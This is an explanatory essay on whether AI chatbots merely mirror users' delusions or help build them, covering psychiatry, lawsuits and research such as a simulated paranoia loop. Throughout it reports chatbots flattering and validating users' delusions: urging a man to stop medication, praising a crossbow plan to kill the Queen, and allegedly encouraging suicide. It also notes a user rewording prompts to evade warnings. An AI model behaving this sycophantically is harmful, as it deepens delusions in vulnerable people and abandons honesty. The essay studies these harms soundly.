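# The mirror argument and responsibility for delusions reinforced by AI chatbots

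## Delusions, chatbots and the claim that AI only mirrors its users

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some people who talk with AI chatbots for long periods have come to believe plainly false things, such as that they are prophets, that they have made a discovery that will save the planet, or that the chatbot is conscious and in love with them. In many of these conversations, the chatbot agreed. According to the mirror argument, the chatbot only reflected a belief or an illness the user already had, so the company that made it is not responsible for the delusion. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of what delusions are and how chatbots produce their replies.

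### Delusion and psychosis

A delusion is, roughly, a false belief that does not change in the face of contrary evidence. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, gives two slightly different definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) shows. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference, that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The chapter on schizophrenia doesn't require the belief to be false, and defines delusions only as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". There is good reason to drop the requirement, because a delusion can happen to be true. A man who has the delusion that his wife is unfaithful may be right, but he is still deluded if no evidence would change his mind.

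The glossary also exempts beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. A chatbot's agreement presumably does not qualify a belief for this exemption, though it may make the user feel less alone in holding it.

Psychosis is a wider term than delusion. It means a loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disordered thought. Psychiatrists use the word constantly but seldom define it. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) observe that neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, properly defines it. The ICD-11 lists typical features, but for a definition Nielsen and Osler go back to the DSM-III of 1980, where "psychotic" indicates "gross impairment in reality testing". A person can also have a delusion with few other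 symptoms. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) describe delusional disorder as a condition in which hallucinations are not prominent and the patient often still manages daily life.

Many healthy people hold odd beliefs, so an odd belief alone doesn't show that someone is ill. Psychologists measure such beliefs with the Peters Delusion Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire whose questions begin "Does it ever feel as if…?" For every yes, the person rates how distressing the belief is, how much it preoccupies them and how sure of it they are. Peters's own summary is "It is not what you believe but how you believe it" (quoted in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, 2012).

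In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) gave the inventory to people with schizophrenia and related disorders, recruited after a hospital stay for acute psychosis, and to a comparison group without such illness. The patients endorsed 7.4 unusual beliefs on average and the comparison group 1.7. But someone in the comparison group endorsed ten, and some patients endorsed none.

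Among the patients, anxiety, depression and repetitive worry correlated with preoccupation and distress, as rated on a clinical scale of delusion severity. Conviction correlated only with how well a patient revised a judgement when new evidence came in, and that link fell just short of significance once the researchers corrected for running several tests. If the pattern is real, a chatbot's constant agreement could strengthen conviction, while its availability at 3 a.m. could worsen preoccupation. This is a guess, because nobody in that study was talking to a chatbot.

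Distress doesn't work well as a measure in the chatbot cases, because many of them involve grandiose beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a delusion can be meaningful and empowering, at least for a time. A man who thinks he has solved a major mathematical problem may be very happy while his family is frantic. Preoccupation and damage to work, sleep and relationships are probably better guides in such cases.

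This suggests a continuum, with superstition and stubborn prejudice towards one end and clinical delusion at the other. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that view because they think people with delusions make the same kinds of reasoning errors as everyone else, only to a greater degree. Others think clinical delusion is different in kind. Nielsen and Osler think psychosis involves estrangement from the world a person shares with others, which can't be captured by counting false beliefs.

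The disagreement bears on responsibility. If delusion lies on a continuum with ordinary belief, the kind of conversation that changes ordinary beliefs could, if repeated enough, lead someone into a delusion. If psychosis is a different kind of state, it is easier to think that the illness developed independently and the chatbot only supplied its subject matter.

### How a chatbot arrives at its replies

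ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a user, the software feeds the conversation into the model, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the reply can sound coherent, sympathetic and authoritative without resting on verified facts. Engineers call the fluent but made-up statements that models sometimes produce "hallucinations", a confusing term here because they are unrelated to the hallucinations patients experience.

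A model with only this training continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those answers are accurate. Training a model on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

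The chatbot's earlier replies can add to this, because the software feeds them back in with the rest of the conversation each time the user sends a message. Suppose a user proposes a formula and the chatbot calls it groundbreaking. Its next reply then continues a text in which the formula has already been praised, fluently and with reasons. So after the first exchange, the chatbot is never working only from the user's words. A defender of the mirror argument can answer that the earlier replies were responses to the user, and that the chatbot would not have praised the formula if he had not brought it up.

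### From a warning to reported cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, tried ChatGPT soon after its release and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. In August 2023 he published an editorial about this in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, summarises his reasoning that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, creates a "cognitive dissonance" that could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he invented examples. In one, the user believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on them through the chatbot. In another, the user believed that they had devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet's climate.

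By August 2025, when Østergaard published a second editorial, users, relatives and journalists had written to him about episodes much like the ones he had imagined. Monthly views of the first editorial had risen from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June that year, as press coverage grew and critics complained of flattery from an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard now says that he is "quite certain" the relationship is causal, but adds that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" and that the hypothesis needs testing. He wants clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure what happens to volunteers' thoughts and mood as they use a chatbot.

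His warning concerned people who were already prone to delusions. That gives the mirror argument some support, since it places part of the cause in the user from the start. But on his account the chatbot also makes a difference to such people, which defenders of the mirror argument have to deny or play down.

The reported cases tend to start with ordinary requests for help with work or study, and users come to trust the chatbot because they find it useful. In the sequence that Olisaeloka and colleagues describe, the conversation then turns personal, emotional or philosophical. Users confide more than they would to a person who might judge them, and the chatbot affirms what they say. Over days or weeks the conversation narrows to a single theme, often while the user is alone and short of sleep. In one well-known case, a man opened ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and spent three weeks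 convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but he became anxious and paranoid, and he slept and ate badly.

In another case, a Manhattan accountant asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. According to the *New York Times* account that Dolan retells, ChatGPT's replies described him as one of "the Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and encouraged him to give up his medication. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to the chatbot before he realised that something was wrong.

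Tong and colleagues sort the reported beliefs into four themes:

- The first is grand or spiritual. One user believed that he was to rescue the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written jointly with a chatbot, which is very close to the example Østergaard had invented in 2023.
- In the second, the user thinks the chatbot is conscious or divine, and often that he woke it. One such user received the title "spark bearer" for bringing a persona called Lumina to life.
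- The third is romantic: the user takes simulated affection for the love of a real partner and may withdraw from friends and family.
- The fourth is persecutory. Chatbots have told users that the FBI was targeting them, and one replied to a user who wanted revenge, "You should be angry".

Au Yeung and colleagues count only three main themes. They acknowledge that persecutory cases exist but do not list persecution as a main theme, and they consider most of the reported delusions grandiose.

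This material cannot show how common such cases are. Most of it comes from journalists, who hear about the dramatic cases, and nobody has counted the people who talk to chatbots just as intensively and come to no harm. OpenAI has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but not how many of them would have shown the same signs without the chatbot. It is also unclear whether the illness or the chatbot use comes first. Someone in the early stages of an illness may turn to a chatbot because of it, and Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this as plausible as the reverse.

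### The dispute over the name

Newspapers call the phenomenon "AI psychosis". It is not a diagnosis, and several clinicians and philosophers would like the phrase to go away.

Their simplest complaint is that most of the cases do not look much like full psychosis. When Au Yeung and colleagues checked the cases for the standard symptoms, they found delusions in nearly all of them, but hallucinations rarely and classic thought disorder hardly at all. Users did withdraw from other people, but they were intensely sociable with the chatbot, unlike the flat withdrawal common in schizophrenia. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Tong and colleagues disagree. They think schizophrenia is a useful comparison, citing bizarre beliefs, severely disrupted daily lives and possible loss of motivation. Both groups rely heavily on the same collection of press reports, which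 will not settle the disagreement, though proper clinical examinations might.

A second complaint is that "AI psychosis", and even more so "AI-induced psychosis", implies that the chatbot caused the illness, which is disputed. Tong and colleagues use "AI-induced psychosis" but explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. Because the term needs this explanation, it will mislead most people who hear it.

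Nielsen and Osler object that the label "AI psychosis" lumps together conditions that psychiatrists have reason to keep apart. They point to an earlier definition from Au Yeung's group, which covered any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after using a chatbot has AI psychosis, even though she has a firm grip on reality and knows that she is anxious. Delusions about the same subject can also occur in different illnesses. The conviction that the neighbours are spying on you can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. The same could well be true of the conviction that ChatGPT is alive.

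*An Echo Chamber of One* argues, however, that a recognised label would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, much as they ask about drugs, and would help regulators keep count of the harm. It compares the label with gaming disorder, which drew attention to problem gaming once it entered the diagnostic manuals. But doctors can ask about chatbots without a new diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that they do so whether or not the label is adopted. They call the cases "AI-associated psychosis", which records that the symptoms and the chatbot use occurred together without asserting that one caused the other. "AI-associated delusions" does the same and also avoids the word "psychosis".

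### The main positions

According to the mirror argument, the user already had the belief or the illness before the conversation began, so the maker of a program that reflected it is not responsible for the delusion. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) compares chatbots to radio, television and the internet, all of which patients have worked into their delusions, but grants that a fluent, responsive system more easily seems to have intentions. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, treat the chatbot as part of the setting and suggest that it may shape how a psychosis starts or what form it takes in a vulnerable person, but they make no causal claim. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, go further and propose that a chatbot may help construct the delusion by echoing the user's language, producing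 endless personal material and validating it without checking it against reality. Olisaeloka and colleagues attribute the harm to a combination of person, product and circumstances, and regard it as preventable because a developer can foresee the risks that combination creates.

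## The case that the illness is the user's and the chatbot only reflects it

In August 2025, David Sacks, who was leading the Trump administration's AI policy, defended the mirror argument on the *All-In* podcast. He said the alarm about "AI psychosis" felt like the "moral panic" over social media, and asked, "What are we talking about here? People doing too much research?" He called the cases "just a manifestation or outlet for pre-existing problems", as reported in Business Insider's *White House AI czar David Sacks says 'AI psychosis' is similar to…* (2025).

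### Sacks and the psychiatrist he quoted

In the All-In Podcast episode *AI Psychosis, America’s Broken Social Fabric, Trump Takes Over DC Police*, much of what Sacks said was about other people's motives. He said journalists would love the idea of AI psychosis because they feared that AI would replace them, trial lawyers because it gave them a new basis for suing AI companies, and some individuals because it would bring them attention. He also argued that Americans' mental health had got much worse from around 2020, with the pandemic and the lockdowns, before ChatGPT came out. His co-host David Friedberg had just said that he knew people who "get broken mentally" after being caught in these loops, but Sacks did not address this.

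A journalist's motive for running a story doesn't make the story false. The argument from timing is better, but few people make the claim it rebuts, that chatbots caused the general decline in mental health.

Sacks's main evidence was a comment to *Time* magazine by John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Torous said he doubted a chatbot by itself was likely to induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors. Sacks read that sentence out accurately but left out the next one: "But people may not know they have this kind of risk" (Hart, 2025, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*).

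Even the sentence Sacks did read out does not support him. Torous said that a chatbot probably needs a risk factor to act on, and Sacks concluded that the risk factor is the only cause. A fire needs oxygen too, but the match is still part of the cause. The omitted sentence matters for blame, because people who don't know they are at risk have no reason to stay away from the product. Calling the risk factors "pre-existing" is also a problem, because Sacks's paraphrase of them included extreme isolation and loneliness, which can both get worse during weeks of chatbot use.

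Torous has since made statements that support each side. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he recalls expecting a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He is comfortable saying that AI is "very rare" as a catalyst, meaning something that sets off psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness. He thinks it is more common for a chatbot to amplify an existing illness, to help develop a story that leads the user into risky acts, or to become the subject of the delusion. In *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?* (Eck, 2026), he says that some people "clearly should not be using AI chatbots", and compares them to patients at high risk of schizophrenia who should avoid cannabis. When he testified to Congress in November 2025, he and the other witnesses proposed making chatbots less sycophantic, which suggests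 that they see chatbots as more than an outlet for an illness.

### Other defenders

Opinion writers tend to put the mirror argument more strongly than clinicians do. The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* discusses a California lawyer with a history of "temporary psychosis" who deteriorated after very long sessions with ChatGPT. His wife recognised the signs because she had seen them before. The article argues that the chatbot was "only the stage on which it played out" and that an honest headline would have read "Man Struggles With Chronic Mental Illness".

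*The True Edge of AI Psychosis*, a University of Kentucky wellness article, uses the mirror metaphor when it says that "AI reflects us back to ourselves." It attributes the cases to loneliness, poor sleep, a mind that was already vulnerable and "an immersive tool that mirrors whatever you bring to it", which makes the product one of the causes. It adds that the reflection "can feel like confirmation" to someone whose sense of reality is fraying, and it ends by hoping for safer systems.

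Clinicians commonly hold that chatbots worsen psychosis but do not create it. A psychiatric clinician writing for the South African site Stuff sees no evidence that AI causes psychosis outright, but reports a concern that it may precipitate or maintain psychosis in susceptible people. Precipitating an illness is surely one way of causing it, so the disagreement is partly about words. A psychiatrist told Business Insider that the technology "supercharged some of their vulnerabilities", referring to his patients. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, uses the mirror metaphor as a warning. Harrison Dupré reports in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* that Sakata has seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI".

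Companies make a version of this argument when families sue them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to do it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that, by his own account, he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The case concerns suicide, but the same reasoning applies to delusion. Google faces a similar suit over the suicide of a Florida man named Gavalas, who used its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI", and Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that a spokesperson described his conversations as part of a long fantasy role-play.

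In public, though, both companies treat fragile users as a concern of theirs. Google conceded in its statement that its models "are not perfect". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that if a user is prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that".

### Three claims in one metaphor

The word "mirror" runs together three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The **content claim** is that the chatbot adds nothing new to what the user brings. The **causal claim** is that the delusion would have come anyway. The **blame claim** is that responsibility therefore lies with the user or the illness, and not with the maker. As an argument:

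1. The chatbot only gave back beliefs that the user had brought to it. (Content claim)
2. The user would have become deluded without the chatbot. (Causal claim)
3. So the maker is not responsible for the delusion, and the user or the illness is. (Blame claim)

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. If a man is considering a run for office and a crowd chants his own slogan back at him, the crowd has contributed no ideas, but it may be the reason he runs. Unlike a mirror, a chatbot can tell the user he is right. He then learns, or thinks he learns, that a well-informed second party shares his view.

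Premise 1 also doesn't follow from premise 2. A person may have been going to fall ill anyway, while the chatbot still supplied much of the content of the delusion. The Manhattan accountant to whom ChatGPT described "the Breakers" might have become deluded that year in any case, but his delusion would probably not have been about Breakers.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose a man in the early stages of schizophrenia brought all his strange ideas to the chatbot himself and would have become deluded whatever he did. Without the chatbot, he might still have been less certain of the delusion, been ill for less time or kept taking his medication. The chatbot's maker could be responsible for any of those differences without being responsible for the delusion itself.

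A defender can strengthen premise 2 and say that nothing whatever would have gone differently. That makes it hard to charge the maker with the harm. But the maker may still have acted wrongly. A night nurse who tells a patient with chest pains to go back to sleep has failed him, even if he would have died under the best of care. Whether the maker of a chatbot has failed a user depends on what it owed him, and neither premise says anything about that. So the argument needs another one, roughly:

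- **Duty premise:** A maker has no duty to prevent its chatbot from reinforcing false beliefs or illnesses that users bring to it.

If this premise is true, the maker is not responsible, but the argument now depends mostly on the premise, which critics of the companies deny. The claim that the user or the illness is to blame also remains unsupported. Nobody is to blame for having schizophrenia, and an illness can't have obligations, so if the maker is not responsible, perhaps no one is.

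In a lawsuit from July 2026, the dispute may depend little on the first two claims. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that, because it lacked safeguards, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He therefore concedes that he was ill and brought delusions to the conversation, but he disputes the duty premise. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). That sounds more like a claim to have taken care than a denial that care was needed.

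### How far users steer the conversation

Users' control over a chatbot supports the content claim. They choose the subject, and they can ask for a story or a role-play, reword a request after a refusal, or switch to another product if the first one is discouraging. OpenAI alleges that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

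Users without any illness also describe steering chatbots. Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, said on *All-In* in July 2025 that he was using chatbots to look for breakthroughs in quantum physics. According to Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’*, he complained that they were "so wedded to what is known" and compared the work to pulling a stubborn donkey. If a chatbot eventually makes strange claims after being pushed like this, those claims are due in large part to the user.

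But Kalanick knew he was pulling. Someone who believes he has consulted an impartial expert, and doesn't notice that his own questions shaped the answer, isn't in control of the conversation, even though he steered it. It also matters that the company decides how easily its chatbot can be led. The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, made this point when he said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

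### Vulnerability and triggers

Whether the delusion would have developed without the chatbot depends on how psychosis starts. Psychiatrists commonly explain this with the stress-vulnerability model, in which an episode begins when stress pushes a vulnerable person past a threshold. The vulnerability may come from a family history of psychosis, an infection before birth, a head injury or a habit of seeing the world as threatening, all of which CU Anschutz's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* lists as risk factors. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* gives a strong drug, a breakup and the loss of a job as examples of triggers.

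Both sides can appeal to this model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people become psychotic when their vulnerability and stress add up to more than 10. Anna's vulnerability is 8 and Ben's is 2. Each spends a month talking to a chatbot all night, which adds 3 to their stress. Anna reaches 11 and becomes psychotic, while Ben reaches 5 and is tired but not psychotic.

Defenders of the mirror argument compare Anna with Ben. They did the same thing and only Anna became ill, so defenders correctly conclude that her vulnerability explains the difference between them. Critics compare what happened to Anna with what would have happened without that month of chatbot use. She would have stayed at 8 and been well, so critics are also right that the chatbot use triggered her illness, even if such use harms only vulnerable people.

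The causal claim compares Anna with and without the chatbot, so Ben's good health doesn't establish it. It also requires that some other stress of more than 2 was about to affect her. If Anna's vulnerability were 9.9, we could safely assume that something else would soon have made her ill, since almost any stress would be enough. At 8, she might have stayed well for years, or even permanently.

In a Harvard Gazette interview, Torous describes two imaginary patients. One is already developing schizophrenia and comes to think that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous says the schizophrenia would probably develop even without the chatbot. The other has a diagnosed illness and is managing it well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps her up all night and away from other people. Her relapse, unlike the first patient's illness, probably would not have happened without the chatbot.

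Simple addition leaves out how symptoms feed one another. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that lost sleep can bring on mania in people prone to it, which then keeps them awake. He suspects that delusions can work similarly. A man who comes to believe he is the Messiah might get excited, lose sleep, think less clearly and become more deluded. If so, a small push from a chatbot early on could have a large effect, at least in people prone to this cycle.

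Some anecdotal clinical evidence counts against the causal claim. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* that he has heard of some cases in which the delusion faded once someone took the person away from the chatbot or told them to ask a different one. People who stop using a chatbot may also start sleeping, seeing their families and taking medication, any of which could explain a recovery. An improvement that followed from asking another chatbot is harder to explain this way. Even so, these cases are evidence about what keeps a delusion going, and the illness might have begun without any chatbot.

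The best evidence that the illness is the user's is how few cases are known among so many users. Hundreds of millions of people regularly use ChatGPT and Gemini, and Alexander's rough survey of his readers suggests that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000 is affected each year. Some people would develop psychosis while using chatbots even if chatbots were harmless. Psychosis most often begins at around 18 to 21, and according to the University of Michigan Medical School article, 22% of Americans of that age use generative AI for mental health advice. Every year some of them will fall ill during a long conversation by coincidence, and their families will find the transcripts.

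The rarity of these cases is a good reason to doubt any individual story, but it doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. A product can be safe for nearly everyone and still injure a few, as peanuts can kill someone who is allergic. Rarity does affect how much anyone can reasonably ask of the maker; we label peanuts, for example, but don't ban them.

### Freedom, stigma and surveillance

There are serious arguments for something close to the duty premise, though it looks heartless when stated baldly. One is that adults are entitled to explore strange ideas. Alexander has a relative who believes in "noctogenesis", a theory of evolution that borrows from quantum mechanics. He is happily married, retired after running a successful business, and shows no sign of mental illness. He had the theory before he had a chatbot, and the chatbot has only made it easier for him to research and write about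 it. It would be insulting for a company to treat him as a patient.

It would also be difficult for a company to know whom to treat that way. Alexander points out that, because psychiatry exempts shared beliefs, a thousand people do not count as psychotic if social media leads them all to believe the same crazy thing, but they do if chatbots lead each of them to believe a different one. He asks whether this is a real difference or "an accounting convention". A company with a duty to police delusion would have to draw a line that psychiatrists find hard to draw, and would have a strong incentive to play safe by shutting down conversations about religion, conspiracy theories and amateur physics.

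Many users also want an agreeable chatbot. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre recalls in PBS News' *What to know about AI psychosis* that OpenAI faced a customer backlash when it tried a less sycophantic version. In the Gavalas case, Google has turned the appeal to freedom into a legal argument. It invokes the First Amendment and contends that nobody can base a tort claim on the "words and ideas" a user exchanges with a general-purpose AI model, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

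But the freedom to explore an idea is different from a right to hear that it is brilliant. Alexander's relative could work on noctogenesis just as freely with a chatbot that pointed out flaws in the idea, and the book might be better. The backlash shows that people enjoy agreement, but not that they have consented to being misled, least of all when they have asked for an honest opinion.

The surveillance argument is harder to answer. A company that must protect vulnerable users has to find out who they are, either by scanning conversations for signs of illness or by asking about psychiatric history. Hart reports that Ricardo Twumasi, a lecturer in psychosis studies at King's College London, has suggested real-time monitoring for distress. If companies also acted on Torous's remark that some people should not use chatbots at all, they might turn customers away because of a diagnosis. People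 with schizophrenia who use a chatbot for shopping lists and job applications would lose access, and others would learn to hide their symptoms.

Chat records can also end up outside the company. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to give his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who was suing. The man had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. That is a far better reason to intervene than an odd belief. Still, people who have confided delusions to a chatbot might be alarmed that a court can order the company to hand over their chats.

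These objections are strong against a duty to detect delusional users and intervene, but weak against a duty to make the chatbot less flattering to everybody, because a company can do that without knowing who is ill. So the duty premise is too broad as it stands, and a defender of the mirror argument needs some other reason why makers may leave the flattery in. Twumasi has also proposed a "digital advance directive", in which people set limits on their chatbot while they are well. That leaves the decision with the user, although someone may well try to cancel the directive during a grandiose episode.

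## The case that the chatbot is a partner in a shared delusion

The mirror argument assumes that we can separate what the user brought to a conversation from what the chatbot gave back. The main rival view is that we can't, because user and chatbot build the delusion together over days or weeks. Each message shapes the next reply, and each reply shapes the next message, until it makes little sense to ask whose idea it was. Some defenders of this view compare the result to *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), a rare condition in which two closely associated people share a delusion.

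The rival view could be right even if the comparison to a shared delusion is poor. It requires only that the chatbot added material or conviction that the user would otherwise have lacked. The comparison is still worth testing, because psychiatrists have argued for almost 150 years about who influences whom when two people become deluded together.

### A loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, gave the view its best-known form, and the journal *Nature Mental Health* published it in 2026. They call their mechanism "bidirectional belief amplification", or two-way amplification: user and chatbot each make the other more likely to endorse a false belief. It works roughly like this:

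1. Training on people's ratings has already made the chatbot inclined to agree.
2. A user brings a worry, for example that his colleagues are shutting him out.
3. The chatbot treats the worry as reasonable, in fluent and confident prose. The user takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider.
4. His belief becomes firmer. So does his attachment to the chatbot, which seems to understand him better than his colleagues do.
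5. He states the belief more strongly in his next message, and the chatbot's next reply starts from there.
6. The more he talks to the chatbot, the less he talks to anyone who might disagree.

Dohnány and colleagues describe a "single-person echo chamber" in which users get their own interpretations back "distorted and amplified". They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk, because such people tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence. Socially anxious people may also prefer a companion that can't reject them.

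A simulation tested whether a user and a chatbot could reinforce each other's paranoia in such a loop. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an office worker with a set level of paranoia, who began, "I noticed my team didn't invite me to lunch yesterday." A second copy played the chatbot, with one of six personalities that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third rated each message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid message from the other, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

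The 0.45 is consistent with the mirror argument, since a mirror would also look more paranoid when the user did. The view that the chatbot is a partner depends on the 0.37, which is the weaker half of the experiment because no human took part. GPT-4o-mini played a paranoid office worker, and the figure measures how it wrote that part. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, because they thought a long conversation might push a real chatbot into that role. They accept that little can be learned about human minds from the simulation, and only real chat logs can show whether users respond in the same way.

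Influence in both directions doesn't guarantee a runaway loop, either. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so one extra point of paranoia in the user adds only about a sixth of a point back through the chatbot. An effect that small dies out unless the user also keeps most of the paranoia he already had. People with delusions do keep it, because delusions are defined by their persistence.

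David Sacks suspected the motives of people who raise this kind of alarm. Three of the nine researchers behind this proposal work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, so hostility to the industry is not an obvious motive. The group also acknowledges that much of the proposal is speculative.

### What the chatbot adds

The loop could explain how a belief becomes firmer, but not where a delusion's content comes from. Augustin and colleagues try to explain both with a three-part "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have experienced it.

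*Linguistic alignment* means that the chatbot copies the form of the user's language, such as its vocabulary and sentence length. Augustin and colleagues review an analysis of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's style more slowly. In one press report, a man in a panic wrote to his chatbot partner in short bursts, and its usually long replies became short too: "You have reached me. I am right here." This copying may make the chatbot sound like someone who thinks as the user does, even if it doesn't agree with anything the user says.

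*Hyperpersonalized generation* means that the chatbot produces new material from the user's own life and ideas for as long as the user wants it, whereas a friend would get tired or annoyed. Augustin and colleagues recount the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, it suggested that she was behaving like "someone protecting a surveillance asset". In August 2025 Soelberg killed her and then himself.

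Soelberg supplied the suspicion and the receipt, and by asking for hidden messages he made it likely that the chatbot would report some. But the chatbot introduced the sigil, which is hard to reconcile with the content claim, that a chatbot adds nothing new.

The third part is sycophancy, which Augustin and colleagues think may matter most. They cite preliminary evidence that sycophantic replies make people surer of their beliefs, and other work suggesting that chatbots are more sycophantic towards users who sound sure. If both findings hold up, the user's certainty and the chatbot's sycophancy would form their own feedback loop.

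Each part of the spiral has separate evidence, but nobody has shown that the parts combine to produce delusions, and Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. They say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The spiral alone also can't explain why so few users are affected, so it needs some account of what makes those users vulnerable. Augustin and colleagues think that users with no earlier illness may be more like people who join cults or come to believe conspiracy theories than like people who develop schizophrenia.

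### Osler and the man with the crossbow

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues, more radically, that a delusion can be spread across a person and a machine. She starts from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what brain tissue does for other people. Osler thinks this is a matter of degree: the more a person trusts a tool, personalises it and keeps it within reach, the more it becomes part of their thinking, and a chatbot rates highly on all three.

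A chatbot, unlike a notebook, also answers. We often rely on other people to confirm what is real, as when someone hears a ringing noise and asks their partner if they hear it too. Osler argues that a chatbot can seem to give this confirmation, even to a user who knows it is not a person. It is then both a tool for thinking and what she calls a "quasi-Other", a companion who appears to share the user's world.

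Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He identified with the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, and wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. For three weeks he had been talking to "Sarai", a girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. By Osler's account, the chatbot called his plan "very wise" and told him he was "very well trained". Psychiatrists have long noticed that many patients don't act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement helped turn Chail's beliefs into action.

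The judge's account makes this harder to believe. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Hilliard wrote that Chail conceived the plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December. He found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and perhaps since September, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness.

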